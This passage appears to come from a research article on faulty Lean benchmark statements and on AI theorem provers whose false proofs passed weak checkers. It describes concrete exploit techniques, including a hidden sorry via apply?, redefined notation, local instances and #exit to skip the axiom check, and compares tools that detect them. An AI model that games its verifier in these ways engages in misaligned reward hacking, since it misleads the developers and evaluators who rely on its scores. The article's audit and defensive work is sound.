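The fault is in `1 / 4`. Lean infers the type of an exponent separately from that of the base, and it treats bare numerals as natural numbers by default. Division of natural numbers rounds down, so this `1 / 4` is 0, as Sébastien Gouëzel pointed out in the thread. The `1 / 5` on the same line is an ordinary fraction because Lean compares it with a real number.

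Since 11⁰ is 1 and every power of 1 is 1, the assumption `h` amounts to 1 = 1/5, from which any conclusion follows. Zhu gave a one-line proof, `norm_num at h`, which does the arithmetic in `h`, reduces it to `False`, and so finishes the proof. DeepSeek's model used `exfalso`, a tactic that discards the goal and requires a contradiction instead.

One way to correct the statement is to mark the 1 as a real number, here and in the conclusion:

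```lean
    (h : ((11 : ℝ) ^ ((1 : ℝ) / 4)) ^ (3 * x - 3) = 1 / 5) :
```

Harmonic had already fixed the problem in its version of miniF2F, but according to Rute, other developers avoided that version because it splits the problems differently between training and testing. Zhu sent a correction to the Numina and Kimi teams, and Mert Ünsal merged it the same day.

DeepSeek's model got credit for this problem without being given a correct statement of it. Without that credit, its test score would be 216 of 244, or 88.5% instead of 88.9%. The model could probably have proved the corrected statement, since the mathematics is easy. Kimina-Prover was given the same faulty statement and did not prove it, but it might have proved the corrected one.

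### A period of zero

A similar fault affected `imosl_2011_c6` in CombiBench, a problem from the shortlist for the 2011 International Mathematical Olympiad. It concerns an infinite word in the letters a and b that repeats with minimal period N, where N is greater than 2ⁿ. The task is to find n different finite words U for which Ua, Ub, aU and bU all appear in the infinite word. An early version of the formal statement expressed "minimal" as follows:

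```lean
(hW' : ∀ N' < N, ¬Function.Periodic W N')
```

The assumption `hW'` is that no number `N'` below N is a period of the word W. But `N'` can be 0, and shifting a word by zero places leaves it unchanged, so 0 counts as a period of every word and the assumption contradicts itself. Also requiring `0 < N'` fixes this. Ammanamanchi and colleagues print a model-generated proof that applies `hW'` to 0 and derives the theorem from the contradiction, but they don't name the model. CombiBench's maintainers have since corrected the statement.

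*CombiBench*, a thread opened by Liu (2025), records many other faults that Lean users found in the benchmark within two days of its release. At least two people had reviewed each problem beforehand. Jason Rute checked the first three problems and counted "2.5 errors". One of these errors was in `balticway_2015_p7`, which required points in a graph to be adjacent to themselves, something Lean's definition of a graph rules out. Joseph Myers looked at olympiad problems he had helped to coordinate and came to believe that almost all of the benchmark's statements were wrong.

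Myers thought the errors probably invalidated CombiBench's leaderboard, since some models had likely solved problems that a mistake had made much easier. He asked the team to publish every accepted solution, because reading a proof is a good way to notice when it has little to do with the original problem. Liu replied that the team's paper already included most of the seven solutions its best model had found.

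The next day, Ren and colleagues reported 12 solved CombiBench problems. They excluded 23 of the 100 problems because the statements either didn't work in Lean 4.9.0 or contained several `sorry`s. Neither filter removes a statement that compiles but formalises the problem incorrectly.

### How common the faults are

Ammanamanchi and colleagues looked for such errors on a larger scale by running automatic checkers over miniF2F, ProofNet, FormalMATH, CombiBench and ProverBench. ProofNet has 371 undergraduate problems, and FormalMATH has 5,560 problems from school to university level. The checkers produced 4,833 findings. They count 398 of these as mechanically certified, meaning that Lean can confirm that the statement is unprovable or empty.

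Most findings are only warnings. For example, a checker flags a division if Lean's automation can't prove that the denominator is non-zero, because Lean defines division by zero as 0. Another looks for whole-number divisions that round down, such as 1/4, which is the fault in `mathd_algebra_275`. Many flagged statements are still correct. When the auditors had a language model review the warnings for ProverBench, it dismissed about a third of them.

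The totals also count some faults more than once, because the audit covers 13 released versions of the five benchmarks, including seven of miniF2F, two of which contain the same statements. Dividing the 4,833 findings by the number of problems would therefore not give an error rate. FormalMATH accounts for 3,250 of the findings.

Half of the 398 certified faults are `axiom` declarations in ProverBench, DeepSeek's own benchmark. Some of these introduce contradictions. One problem concerns a linear function T with T(1, 0) = 3, but the formal version introduces T as an arbitrary linear function and then declares the equation as an axiom. The axiom therefore applies to every linear function, including the one that is always 0, so it implies that 0 = 3. Eric Wieser derived `False` from it in one line. Other axioms are less harmful. Zhu noticed that some of them state part (a) of a question so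 that a solver can use it in part (b), which is bad practice but creates no contradiction if part (a) is true. So 398 is probably too high a count of unprovable or empty statements.

Rute warned that DeepSeek's model might have "solved" some of the contradictory problems, which would inflate its ProverBench score of 59.1%. Outsiders can't check this, because DeepSeek has not published its ProverBench proofs.

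### Which way the scores move

A wrong statement can also lower a score. Ammanamanchi and colleagues chose 20 problems with certified faults that made them unprovable, corrected them by hand, and ran two provers on both versions:

| Prover | Solved before correction | Solved after correction |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | 0 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Kimina-Prover-8B | 0 of 20 | 2 of 20 |

The zeros were inevitable because an unprovable statement has no correct proof. The experiment did show that the provers could solve a few of these problems once someone had stated them properly. It could not have found an inflated score, because the auditors selected only unprovable statements.

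As evidence of inflated scores, the audit compares ProofNet with ProofNet#, a version that people have corrected. Many of the original statements omit a condition or part of the task, which makes them easier. The provers scored lower on the corrected version, but the audit gives no figures. Inflation is better documented for PutnamBench, where two faulty statements had raised DeepSeek's count of solved problems from 47 to 49.

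Errors that lower a score may also be easier for developers to notice. Ren and colleagues corrected three miniF2F statements before testing, at least two of which were false. For instance, a misplaced bracket in `induction_sum_odd` made the sum of the first two odd numbers 3 instead of 4. A model will keep failing to prove a false statement but can prove one whose assumptions contradict each other, so a developer who investigates only the failures will miss the errors that raise the score.

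Some formal statements are correct but harder to prove than the original problems. Deming Xu could not get DeepSeek's model to prove `amc12b_2021_p3`, an equation with nested fractions. On paper, values of x that make a denominator zero are ruled out, but a Lean proof has to deal with them because division by zero in Lean still gives a number.

### What a similarity score can detect

Yang and colleagues tried to measure how often problems were wrongly formalised in DeepSeek's results. They report that 15.2% of the same miniF2F test problems whose proofs had all passed their kernel check were misaligned, meaning that the formal statement did not match the problem in ordinary language. If the rate refers to the 217 solved problems, 33 were misaligned.

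The figure comes from SBERT, a language model that turns a text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A low similarity counts as misalignment. Yang and colleagues point out that their result is within 1.2 percentage points of a rate that human experts had found. But two methods can flag the same share of problems without flagging the same problems. If experts flagged 33 of 217 problems and a program flagged 33 at random, the rates would match exactly, but only about five problems would be on both lists.

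Such a score is also likely to miss the worst faults. The wrong and corrected versions of `mathd_algebra_275` differ only in the type of a number, and those of `imosl_2011_c6` differ by one small condition. Either difference will barely affect a measure of overall similarity.

In *Beyond LLM Judge*, Mei and Douglas (2026) tested other automatic methods on formal statements that people had already labelled as right or wrong. These methods included FormalAlign, a model trained to score how well a formal statement matches its source, and GPT-5.5, a general language model that they asked for a verdict.

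| Test set | Wrong statements in the whole set | Wrong among those FormalAlign accepted | Wrong among those GPT-5.5 accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formulas for special functions | 61% | 42% | 16% |
| Graduate-level problems | 30% | 35% | 4% |
| ProofNet | 56% | 80% | 15% |

On ProofNet, FormalAlign accepted 20 statements, and 16 of them were wrong. Accepting 20 at random would have given a better result. A different threshold might improve the figures, and Yang and colleagues used a different scorer. Still, the comparison is a strong reason not to treat 15.2% as the share of faulty problems until someone has checked the flagged statements by hand.

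GPT-5.5 did much better, but language models can also overlook contradictory assumptions. In one of Mei and Douglas's own examples, the source lists the zeros of a function by increasing absolute value, while the Lean version lists them by increasing real part. The zeros cannot be listed in that order, so the assumptions contradict each other, but every language-model judge accepted the statement.

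Mei and Douglas caught this error with a mechanical test in which they replace the theorem's conclusion with a meaningless placeholder and compile the proof again. If the proof still compiles, it never used the conclusion, most likely because the assumptions are contradictory.

### Whether these proofs are exploits

When Zhu reported `mathd_algebra_275`, Rute answered that "MiniF2F is a mess". Zhu agreed, but was suggesting that DeepSeek's model "may have learned to recognize and exploit some formalization errors" during reinforcement learning. Ammanamanchi and colleagues blame the benchmark, although their caption describes the CombiBench proof as "exploiting" the faulty assumptions.

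DeepSeek's training method makes Zhu's suggestion plausible. Ren and colleagues trained on many statements that models had translated from ordinary language. For reinforcement learning, they kept the problems that the model could sometimes solve. This rule removes false statements, because the model never proves them, but it keeps a contradictory statement if the model occasionally finds the contradiction. Each such proof earns a reward. Rute recalled that an earlier DeepSeek paper had described tests for false and contradictory statements. If DeepSeek still used those tests, the model would have had fewer chances to learn to exploit contradictions.

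The proof of `mathd_algebra_275` is weak evidence of a habit of exploiting contradictions, however. The theorem's conclusion, 1 = 121/25, is itself false, so any successful proof had to use the contradiction in the assumptions. Rute noted the same of `balticway_2015_p7` when he found the error. Simplifying the assumptions is also a normal first step in a Lean proof, so a prover could come across this contradiction incidentally. Still, Kimina-Prover missed a one-line proof despite having up to 8,192 attempts, so provers don't always find it.

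In `imosl_2011_c6`, the prover could either use the intended argument or derive a contradiction from the faulty assumption. The intended argument would still work, because the assumption contains everything that the original problem says about the period. But that argument is hard enough for an olympiad shortlist, while the contradiction takes a few lines. Even a prover with no particular tendency to exploit faulty formalisations would be likely to find the shorter proof first.

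None of these proofs is an exploit under the strict definition, but Zhu's question still matters for interpreting scores, because a model that has learned to look for contradictions will gain more from a faulty benchmark than an equally capable model that hasn't. The same habit would help someone find errors in a benchmark.

To separate the two explanations, a researcher could take problems that the model reliably solves and add a realistic error to each, such as allowing a minimal period to be 0, while leaving the normal proof available. The placeholder test would then identify many of the proofs that rely on the contradiction. It would miss some, because a proof may begin with steps that depend on the form of the conclusion and use the contradiction only later.

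The count is best compared with that of the same model just before reinforcement learning, because a model in the habit of simplifying a problem's assumptions would produce some of these proofs even without that training. If the earlier version used the contradictions about as often, Zhu's explanation would lose most of its support. A clear increase after training, on problems that both versions could solve normally, would be good evidence that the reward had taught the model to look for contradictions.

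## What the release documents of other provers say and leave out

DeepSeek and Meituan have acknowledged exploits in their provers. The developers of Goedel-Prover-V2, Kimina-Prover and Leanabell-Prover-V2 have reported none. All three groups rewarded proofs that Lean accepted, and all reported using versions of Lean earlier than 4.20.0, which finished repairing the `apply?` fault. Two of them used Lean 4.9, in which DeepSeek's false proofs produced no warning. Whether the three groups would have noticed a similar exploit therefore depends on what else their checkers looked for.

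### Goedel-Prover-V2

The models came out in July 2025, two months after Lean users had published the fault. Lin and colleagues still evaluated them in Lean 4.9.0-rc1, the version used for earlier provers. Keeping that version makes scores comparable but also retains its faults.

On the model card posted to its Hugging Face account, Goedel-LM, the team names `repl_scheduler.py` as the file that runs Lean. Neither the card nor the paper describes any test beyond whether Lean accepts the proof, and neither mentions banned tactics, a comparison with the original statement or an axiom check. In *Discussion* (2025), a Lean Zulip thread about the release, team member Shange Tang explained that a problem counts as solved once Lean verifies one attempt, but did not say what verification involved.

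Lean's messages matter more for this prover than for DeepSeek's because they are also part of the model's input. After a failed attempt, the model receives the compiler's errors and rewrites the proof, up to two times in the main experiments. Half of the inputs in reinforcement learning were repair tasks of this kind. If Lean doesn't report an error, the model has nothing to repair and the attempt counts as a success.

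The way Lin and colleagues filtered training inputs could have limited some exploits by accident. They drew eight attempts per input and dropped inputs on which none passed or more than 75% did. A general exploit like those Meituan found would soon pass on seven or eight attempts, and training would then stop using that problem. But a hard problem on which an exploit worked once in eight attempts would stay in. DeepSeek's `apply?` trick was closer to this second kind of exploit, since the model used it only occasionally.

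Lin and colleagues took more care over formal statements than over proofs. People who examined a sample of unsolved problems from an existing training set found that over 80% were wrongly formalised. The team therefore had language models vote on whether each new translation was faithful, and tried to prove the negations of unsolved statements. They also found three olympiad problems in miniF2F whose formal versions were too weak or did not match the original. One problem asks for the value of f(4, 1981), but its formal version requires only a general recurrence, an intermediate step.

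Proving the negation exposes false statements but not contradictory assumptions. Refuting a theorem requires a case where the assumptions hold and the conclusion fails, and contradictory assumptions never all hold at once. The test also covers only problems the prover failed to solve, so it would miss any the prover had solved through a contradiction.

Forum users discussed the model until December 2025. They asked about installation, speed and support for newer versions of Lean, and one reported poor results on geometry problems. Nobody in the thread reported an exploit or re-checked a published proof. The files that Yang and colleagues had hoped to audit contained only unproved statements.

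### Kimina's open training recipe

For *Kimina-Prover Preview*, the Numina and Kimi teams rewarded only accepted proofs and filtered the model's answers by format. At least 60% of the final Lean code had to appear in the preceding reasoning, which makes the model's approach easier to follow. The teams also corrected eight unsolvable miniF2F statements, though these could only have lowered a score.

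Numina's *Kimina-Prover-RL* (2025) describes a simplified version of the training system, published with its code and two small models. The larger one, with 1.7 billion parameters, scored 76.2% on miniF2F at pass@32. An output earns a reward if the Kimina Lean Server verifies its code and the answer passes a series of format checks. Those checks reject answers with

- missing or duplicate code blocks
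- repetitive reasoning
- too many comments
- too little overlap between the reasoning and the final proof.

Long answers also incur a penalty. None of this tests whether the proof is valid, so a well-presented false proof would pass. The article does not mention banned tactics, a comparison of statements or any exploits.

It also doesn't specify how the training code reads the server's reply. When Marco Dos Santos ran one of DeepSeek's false proofs through the server in May 2025, the reply reported no error but marked the proof as incomplete. A program that looked for errors would have accepted the proof unless it also checked for completeness.

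The difference may explain why `apply?` proofs passed the first test, a scan for the word `sorry`, even though Vamshi and Yang used the same server. "Verified by the Kimina server" can therefore mean two things, depending on the code that calls it.

### Leanabell-Prover-V2

Of the provers without a reported exploit, Leanabell-Prover-V2 had the most direct way to acquire one. *Leanabell-Prover-V2* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes two 7B models from the Chinese video company Kuaishou. One continues the training of DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, the model that had used the `apply?` fault, and the other starts from a small Kimina model. The experiments ran in DeepSeek's testing environment with Lean 4.9.0.

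Before reinforcement learning, Ji and colleagues trained the models on about 7,000 examples, some of them proofs that the two base models had written and Lean had accepted, and others failed proofs that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had repaired. The reward during reinforcement learning depended slightly on format and more on whether the code compiled. The model writes out the whole theorem along with its proof, so it could change the statement. Ji and colleagues don't describe checking the statement against the original, and they don't mention the `apply?` fault.

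Ji and colleagues also tried a more detailed reward, based on a record of every tactic in the proof and the goals before and after it. One component rewarded the model for the share of open goals that a tactic removed, so a tactic that left none earned the maximum. A failed `apply?` would have earned that maximum when only one goal was open, because it fills the goal with a hidden `sorry` and Lean then lists no goals. Ji and colleagues dropped this component because it led to a lower score on miniF2F than the simple reward (67.2% against 68.4%). The detailed reward used the proof record only to judge efficiency, not to look for illegal code as Meituan did with a syntax tree.

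During training of the DeepSeek-based model, the reward rose and more problems had every attempt accepted. Ji and colleagues took this as a sign of better problem-solving. Its benchmark results improved much less:

| Benchmark, at pass@128 | DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | After Leanabell training |
|---|---|---|
| miniF2F test half | 76.2% | 78.2% |
| ProofNet test half | 25.4% | 25.2% |
| ProverBench | 50.8% | 48.7% |

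Ordinary causes could explain why this model's reward rose while its benchmark scores stayed flat, though an exploit can produce the same pattern. Ji and colleagues trained the model on only 1,700 statements, so it may have overfitted, and they suggest that DeepSeek's earlier training had left little room for improvement. The flat scores also make a general exploit unlikely, since one would have raised them sharply if the evaluation used the same checker as the reward, but they don't rule out an occasional exploit. The paper has no results for PutnamBench, where DeepSeek's model had produced most of its known false proofs.

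Ji and colleagues produced their training statements with Kimina-Autoformalizer-7B, a model that translates problems into Lean. When Lin and colleagues tested translators on 300 problems, Kimina's translator produced acceptable statements for 161, and Lin and colleagues' own did so for 228. Ji and colleagues kept the statements that their prover solved in one-eighth to one-half of its attempts, but this filter, like DeepSeek's, can keep contradictory statements.

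### The releases compared

In the table, "none described" refers to the developers' published accounts. Their code may contain further checks.

| System | Lean version | What the reward checked | Banned items | Exploit reported | Outside check of proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | 4.9.0 | Lean's messages, probably | none described | yes, after outsiders found it | miniF2F archive, 49 PutnamBench proofs, new samples |
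| Goedel-Prover-V2 | 4.9.0-rc1 | whether Lean accepts the proof | none described | no | new samples from the 8B model |
| Kimina-Prover Preview | 4.15.0 | whether Lean accepts the proof, and format | none described for Lean code | no | all 197 miniF2F test proofs |
| Kimina-Prover-RL | not stated | whether the Kimina server verifies the proof, and format | badly formatted answers only | no | none known |
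| Leanabell-Prover-V2 | 4.9.0 | whether the code compiles, and format | none described | no | none known |
| LongCat-Flash-Prover | 4.15 | compilation and theorem text, later also the syntax tree | nine patterns, after the repair | yes, by the developer | none known |

The table omits ByteDance's Seed-Prover because it isn't an open release. Lin and colleagues report that it solved 331 PutnamBench problems, far more than any prover in the table, but outsiders cannot sample the model to see how it solved them.

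Some newer papers are more specific about what counts as a proof. *Goedel-Code-Prover* (2026), which describes a prover for verifying computer programs, reports that its developers kept finished proofs for training only if the Lean kernel accepted them. They also built a tactic that searches for counterexamples to a proposed lemma by trying random inputs. This test could expose a false lemma even if Lean failed to report a hole in its proof, but it would not expose a hole in the proof of a true lemma.

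*ProofEvolve* (2026) sets out a fuller standard for a system that searches for proofs with existing language models. Every reported proof must compile in Lean 4.29.1 without placeholders or `native_decide`, and then pass a separate axiom check. A similar two-sentence description in the papers on Goedel-Prover-V2 and Leanabell-Prover-V2 would have settled most of the questions about their proofs.

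### The August 2026 tree-search audit

Vamshi and Yang supplied some of the missing evidence by checking the axioms used in newly sampled proofs. They were mainly testing a search method, and the check showed that part of the method's apparent gain on PutnamBench with DeepSeek's 7B model was false.

The search builds a tree of proof plans in ordinary language. One copy of the model suggests the next step, another rates the suggestion, and a third writes complete Lean proofs that follow the plan. Each plan earns a reward between 0 and 2, the sum of the rating and the share of its proofs that the checker accepts. To choose where to continue, the search starts at the top of the tree and repeatedly moves to the branch with the highest value of

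Q + √2 · √(ln N / n)

Here Q is the branch's average reward so far, n is the number of visits to it, and N is the number of visits to its parent. The second term favors branches the search has rarely tried. A false proof that the checker accepts raises Q as much as a real one does, so the search may then make more attempts with a plan that led the model to cheat.

The search cannot have taught the model to produce false proofs, because Vamshi and Yang left the weights unchanged. The model also produced false proofs when they sampled it directly. The behavior must therefore come from its earlier training, although the search could make it more frequent.

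The proportions give little sign that the search favored false proofs over real ones:

| Attempts per problem | False share, direct sampling | False share, tree search |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 4 of 13 (31%) | 11 of 27 (41%) |
| 128 | 8 of 18 (44%) | 19 of 44 (43%) |

The gap at 32 attempts could easily be due to chance, and it disappears at 128. Vamshi and Yang ran PutnamBench only once for each setting, so there could still be a modest effect in either direction.

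The feedback from false proofs is also a poor explanation for the larger number of falsely solved problems, because a problem already counts as solved by the time an accepted false proof raises the value of its branch. The plans are a more likely cause. Vamshi and Yang instruct the model to turn each planned step into an intermediate claim in Lean, and each claim is another place where it can fall back on `apply?`. They also tested a version that generates all its plans at once, without feedback, but report its results only for miniF2F. Running it on PutnamBench would help distinguish between the two explanations.

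The audit is the best outside evidence available on Goedel-Prover-V2-8B. The model solved up to 36 PutnamBench problems with the search, and none of its accepted proofs depended on `sorryAx`. If one in twelve of its apparent solutions had been false, there would have been only about a 4% chance of finding no false ones in a sample of 36. The model may still have a rare exploit, but it does not regularly use the one found in the DeepSeek model.

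This result does not cover the larger 32B model or the 86 PutnamBench problems that Lin and colleagues say it solved. Vamshi and Yang also removed only proofs that depended on `sorryAx`, so a proof that relied on `native_decide` would have stayed in their counts.

A lower score in a newer Lean version would not reveal an exploit either. In measurements by Gu and colleagues, which Vamshi and Yang cite, the 32B model's miniF2F score fell from 90% with the library version for Lean 4.9 to 80% with the version for Lean 4.19. The number of PutnamBench problems it solved fell from 86 to 75. Renamed lemmas and changed tactics can cause such a drop, as they did when RexWang ran DeepSeek's valid proofs in Lean 4.19.0.

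### How much "none reported" tells a reader

In April 2025, DeepSeek-Prover-V2 would itself have appeared in the table with no exploit reported. Its developers had seen the false proofs and described them as a new skill. They did not know the proofs were false, because their checker had accepted them.

A developer's silence about exploits is weak evidence that a prover has none, unless someone would probably have noticed one. Suppose a reader initially gives a prover a 20% chance of having an exploit. If the developer's checker cannot detect it, the developer might stay silent 95% of the time even when the exploit exists, so silence lowers the reader's estimate only to about 19%. If outsiders instead re-check the proofs with a method that would find the exploit 90% of the time, and find nothing, the estimate falls from 20% to about 2%. The 20% is invented, but with other starting figures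 the re-check would still lower the estimate much more than silence does.

There is fairly strong evidence that Kimina-Prover Preview's published miniF2F proofs are genuine, since two groups re-checked all of them. There is also good evidence that Goedel-Prover-V2-8B's proofs contain no hidden `sorry`s. For Leanabell-Prover-V2 and the small Kimina-Prover-RL models, there is little evidence against exploits except that their developers don't mention any and their scores are too low for a general exploit. That is no reason to assume these models use exploits. Anyone could check by running the released weights on PutnamBench and listing the axioms behind each accepted proof, as Vamshi and Yang did for the other models.

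## Which checks catch which exploits

An axiom check after every accepted proof would have exposed DeepSeek's false proofs, but it would have missed many of the tricks Meituan found. If a model redefines a symbol in the theorem, the proof can be valid and rest on no unusual axioms. Lean users and developers have built stricter tools that also check whether the theorem is present and is the right one.

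### The false miniF2F proof, check by check

Forum users working in Lean 4.9.0 tried most of the available checks on DeepSeek's false proof about arithmetic and geometric means, or on a smaller theorem with the same fault.

Compiler messages are the weakest check and don't reveal the gap. A full build with `lake build` compiles the whole project and saves the results in `.olean` files, but it fails only if Lean reports an error, so the false proof passes that too.

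The axiom check does better because Lean never stored the theorem, so `#print axioms` stops with the message "unknown constant". The checker has to treat that message as a rejection, since a script that only searches the output for `sorryAx` would accept the proof. In the *DeepSeek-Prover V2* thread, Jason Rute proposed that a theorem should pass only if the command prints a list of axioms with none beyond the standard three.

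The program lean4checker reads the `.olean` files and rechecks each stored theorem with the kernel. This catches code that adds a theorem to Lean's environment without a kernel check. Niels Voss suggested in *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*, a thread opened by Rute (2025), that the program grew out of Jannis Limperg's 2023 demonstration of a proof of `False` that `#print axioms` did not detect. Lean has included the program as leanchecker since version 4.28.0, according to *Deprecated*, the notice on the program's old project page.

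Rute pointed out in the to-do list for DeepSeek that lean4checker alone finds nothing wrong with DeepSeek's file. This is because the false theorem is not among the stored theorems. Mario Carneiro remarked that a file can pass such a test and "just be empty".

A tool can detect that a theorem is missing only if it is given the theorem to expect. Rob Lewis's autograder marks homework, so the instructor supplies each statement, with `sorry` in place of the proof. The autograder then looks for a complete proof of the same statement in the student's file. When Kim Morrison tried it on the fault in Lean 4.9.0, it reported "Declaration not found in submission". Lewis had adapted that version in a hurry, and Morrison warned people not to rely on it. According to the documentation of the *Lean 4 Gradescope Autograder*, the current version confirms its verdicts with comparator, the strictest tool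 discussed here.

SafeVerify similarly checks AI output. It takes two `.olean` files, one with the reference statement and one with the submission, and replays both through the kernel. For every theorem in the reference, it requires a theorem of the same name and type in the submission, and it allows only the three standard axioms. For DeepSeek's proof, it reported the theorem as "not found in submission".

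Rute worried that SafeVerify lists axioms with the same internal function as `#print axioms`, which wrongly returned empty lists in Lean 4.19. GasStationManager replied that SafeVerify calls the function only after the replay. By then the environment contains only what the kernel has accepted, so a theorem the kernel never checked cannot produce an empty list.

Comparator, which Lean's own developers wrote, also guards against submissions that attack the checker. Lean code can run other programs while it compiles, so a hostile file could alter the tools that are supposed to judge it. The documentation of *Comparator* describes these steps:

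1. It compiles the reference file and the submission in a sandbox, which limits what their code can change on the computer.
2. It exports both results to a plain data format.
3. It checks that the theorem's statement, and everything the statement refers to, is the same in both.
4. It compares the proof's axioms with a list of permitted ones.
5. It replays the submission in the kernel.

Comparator avoids loading `.olean` files, which SafeVerify does load, because a specially crafted file could attack the program that reads it.

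Comparator's documentation suggests that it addresses the `apply?` fault, although Ammanamanchi and colleagues write that it does not. Comparator has to find the named theorem in the submission before it can compare statements, and the compiled file of DeepSeek's false proof contains no such theorem. Nobody seems to have published a comparator run on that proof.

In December 2025, Rute thought comparator was in beta at best and did not know whether anyone used it. The Lean Language Reference now calls it the "gold standard" and recommends it for any proof that may be malicious. An earlier edition gave proof marketplaces and high-reward competitions as examples of high-risk uses, and the current one adds "unaligned AI". *Lean Eval*, a benchmark for formal mathematics, counts a problem as solved only if comparator accepts the submission.

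### When the theorem changes but its text does not

In the *DeepSeek-Prover V2* thread, Deming Xu posted an example that shows why a tool should compare compiled statements rather than source text. The file declares `Real.sqrt`, Mathlib's name for the square root, as new syntax that Lean translates to `id`, the function that returns its input unchanged. It then proves `2 = Real.sqrt 2` with `rfl`. The theorem looks like a claim that 2 is its own square root, but the kernel receives the true statement that 2 equals `id 2`.

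GasStationManager ran SafeVerify on the example, with a reference file that contained the same theorem but not the new syntax. SafeVerify rejected the submission because the required statement was 2 = √2, while the submitted one became `2 = id 2`. Its output also showed that the submitted theorem depended on no axioms, so an axiom check would have passed it.

*A better Lean checker* (Rute, 2025) gives a shorter example that, like Meituan's divisibility trick, uses a local instance. One line makes the plus sign mean multiplication for natural numbers, and `rfl` then proves `1 + 0 = 0` because 1 × 0 is 0. According to Rute, this passes a full build, lean4checker and the axiom check. Lean's `#print` command also displays the statement as `1 + 0 = 0`, so a person who inspects the theorem that way can't see that the plus sign was redefined.

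An exact comparison can also reject legitimate proofs. Rute expected that Lean might sometimes choose different but equivalent instances for the reference and the submission, for example because the prover had added helper lemmas and definitions above the theorem. For a reward or a benchmark, rejecting a legitimate proof is a safer error than accepting an exploit, although the model then gets no credit for real work.

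### Exploits against checks

In this table, "yes" means the check exposes the exploit if the evaluator uses the check properly and writes the reference file independently of the submission.

| Exploit | Messages or full build | Axiom check | lean4checker | SafeVerify | Comparator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden `sorry` (Lean 4.9.0) | no | yes, unknown name | no | yes, theorem missing | yes, theorem missing |
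| `native_decide` | no | yes | older Lean versions only | yes | yes |
| Added axiom | no | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Redefined concept | no | no | no | yes | yes |
| Local instance | no | no | no | yes | yes |
| Early exit | no | only from a separate file | no | yes, theorem missing | yes, theorem missing |
| Misformalised statement | no | no | no | no | no |

Forum users tested every check except comparator on the hidden `sorry`. They also tested SafeVerify on the redefined square root and on `native_decide`, and Rute reported the three failures to catch a local instance. Most of the other entries follow from the tools' documentation, and nobody has reported a test of the early exit.

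An early exit can also defeat the axiom check. If the checker adds `#print axioms` at the end of a file that contains `#exit`, Lean never reaches the command, so the output contains no forbidden axiom. If the command were in a second file that imports the first, Lean would report an unknown name.

Other checks inside the submitted file have a similar weakness. When Leni Aniva suggested a Lean setting that forbids new axioms, Carneiro replied that a model could learn to switch it off.

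Whether lean4checker catches a proof that uses `native_decide` depends on the Lean version. Up to Lean 4.28, lean4checker's replay of the proof fails. Newer versions give each calculation its own axiom, and lean4checker does not restrict axioms, so the proof should pass.

Even SafeVerify and comparator need another check, possibly by a person, when a problem asks for an answer as well as a proof. They check the answer's type but not whether it merely restates the question. If a problem asks whether the Riemann hypothesis is true or false, for example, a submission could give the hypothesis itself as the answer. Comparator's documentation requires an additional verifier, which may be a person, for every challenge of this kind. SafeVerify has the same gap because it lets a submission change any definition that depends on a `sorry` in the reference file.

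The tools also rely on the evaluator to protect the reference. Carneiro noticed that SafeVerify trusts any file that the submission imports, so a submitter who controls an imported file could hide false theorems there. GasStationManager had accepted this because the website that uses SafeVerify takes only single-file submissions. Comparator's guarantee no longer holds if the evaluator has already compiled the submission outside the sandbox, because the submission could have altered the reference file.

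### Strict checking inside the reward

All of these tools can check a finished set of benchmark proofs, but a training run produces far more proofs, which must be checked quickly. GasStationManager still advised developers to use the safest check they can during training. A slower check takes more resources, but fewer than repairing a model that has learned an exploit over a long run.

Chris Bailey disagreed in Rute's thread. Bailey thought a full replay suited headline results but not a training loop, and expected developers to put their own needs, including cost, ahead of any standard tool.

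Neither side gave measurements, but the Kimina Lean Server's speed test allows a rough estimate of the time needed. At the rate the server reached on 64 processor cores, checking one DeepSeek training round of 8,192 attempts would take about seven minutes. Starting a new Lean process for every proof, as comparator does, would raise that to about fourteen minutes, and exporting and replaying the proofs would add more. But a developer has to run the strict check only on proofs that pass the quick one, since the others earn no reward either way. If a quarter of the attempts pass, about 2,000 need the strict check.

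Axiom Math offers both kinds of check as online services. According to its documentation, the *verify_proof* service trusts the Lean environment for speed, and a creative adversary could make invalid proofs appear valid. The *comparator* service is slower and more thorough but supports only Lean 4.21.0.

As a compromise, Rute proposed using a quick check in the training loop that imitates the strict one as closely as possible, and running the strict check every night or week and on all final results. If the two disagree, either Lean has a bug or the model has found an exploit. If 1% of accepted proofs are false, strictly checking just 300 random ones gives a 95% chance of finding at least one false proof. But because the strict check runs later, training may already have rewarded an exploit many times before it is found.

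Listing the axioms and comparing the compiled statement with a reference would have caught DeepSeek's false proofs and most of Meituan's nine patterns. For the exploits reported so far, a developer would not have needed comparator's full protection on every proof attempt. Its sandbox matters if a model learns to attack the computer that runs the checker, which nobody has reported in a released prover.

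Bailey also asked whether the exploit had made DeepSeek's model worse or just inflated its results. Rute guessed that it had done both, but added that developers would never release a model that had learned a more general exploit, such as a setting that turns off the kernel check, because the exploit would quickly ruin the model. If so, exploits in released models will tend to be narrow ones, like DeepSeek's, that leave most of the model's ability intact and are harder to notice.

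### Canary theorems

In *A more robust RL pipeline?*, GasStationManager assumed that every checker will have some undiscovered fault and looked for ways to detect one during training. One idea is to mix in "canaries", which are statements known to be false. If the checker accepts a proof of one, it is faulty. A variant includes a statement and its negation, so the developer doesn't need to know which is false. Lin and colleagues ran a similar negation test for Goedel-Prover-V2, but only on unsolved statements, so they could not have seen a prover "prove" both.

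The number of canaries needed depends on how often the model uses the exploit. If the exploit appears once in a thousand attempts, the developer needs about 3,000 attempts at canaries for a 95% chance of seeing it, or 94 canaries at 32 attempts each. That number is practical, but the calculation assumes that the exploit works on canaries as well as on real problems. An added axiom would "prove" any canary, but the cardinal version of DeepSeek's exploit works only on goals about natural numbers, so canaries about real numbers would not have revealed it.

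Rute objected that a language model may not seriously attempt an obviously false statement, so the canaries would have to look plausible, for example true theorems with one condition missing. Rute suggested that DeepSeek's model may have treated its `apply?` step as legitimate reasoning, in which case it might not have used the step on a theorem it recognised as false.

GasStationManager also warned that if developers discard every version of the model that a canary catches, they may end up with one that cheats only on other problems. Penalising accepted canary proofs could have the same effect, because the model would learn to stop cheating only on canaries. A developer could reduce this risk by leaving canaries out of the reward and treating an accepted canary proof only as a signal to stop and repair the checker.

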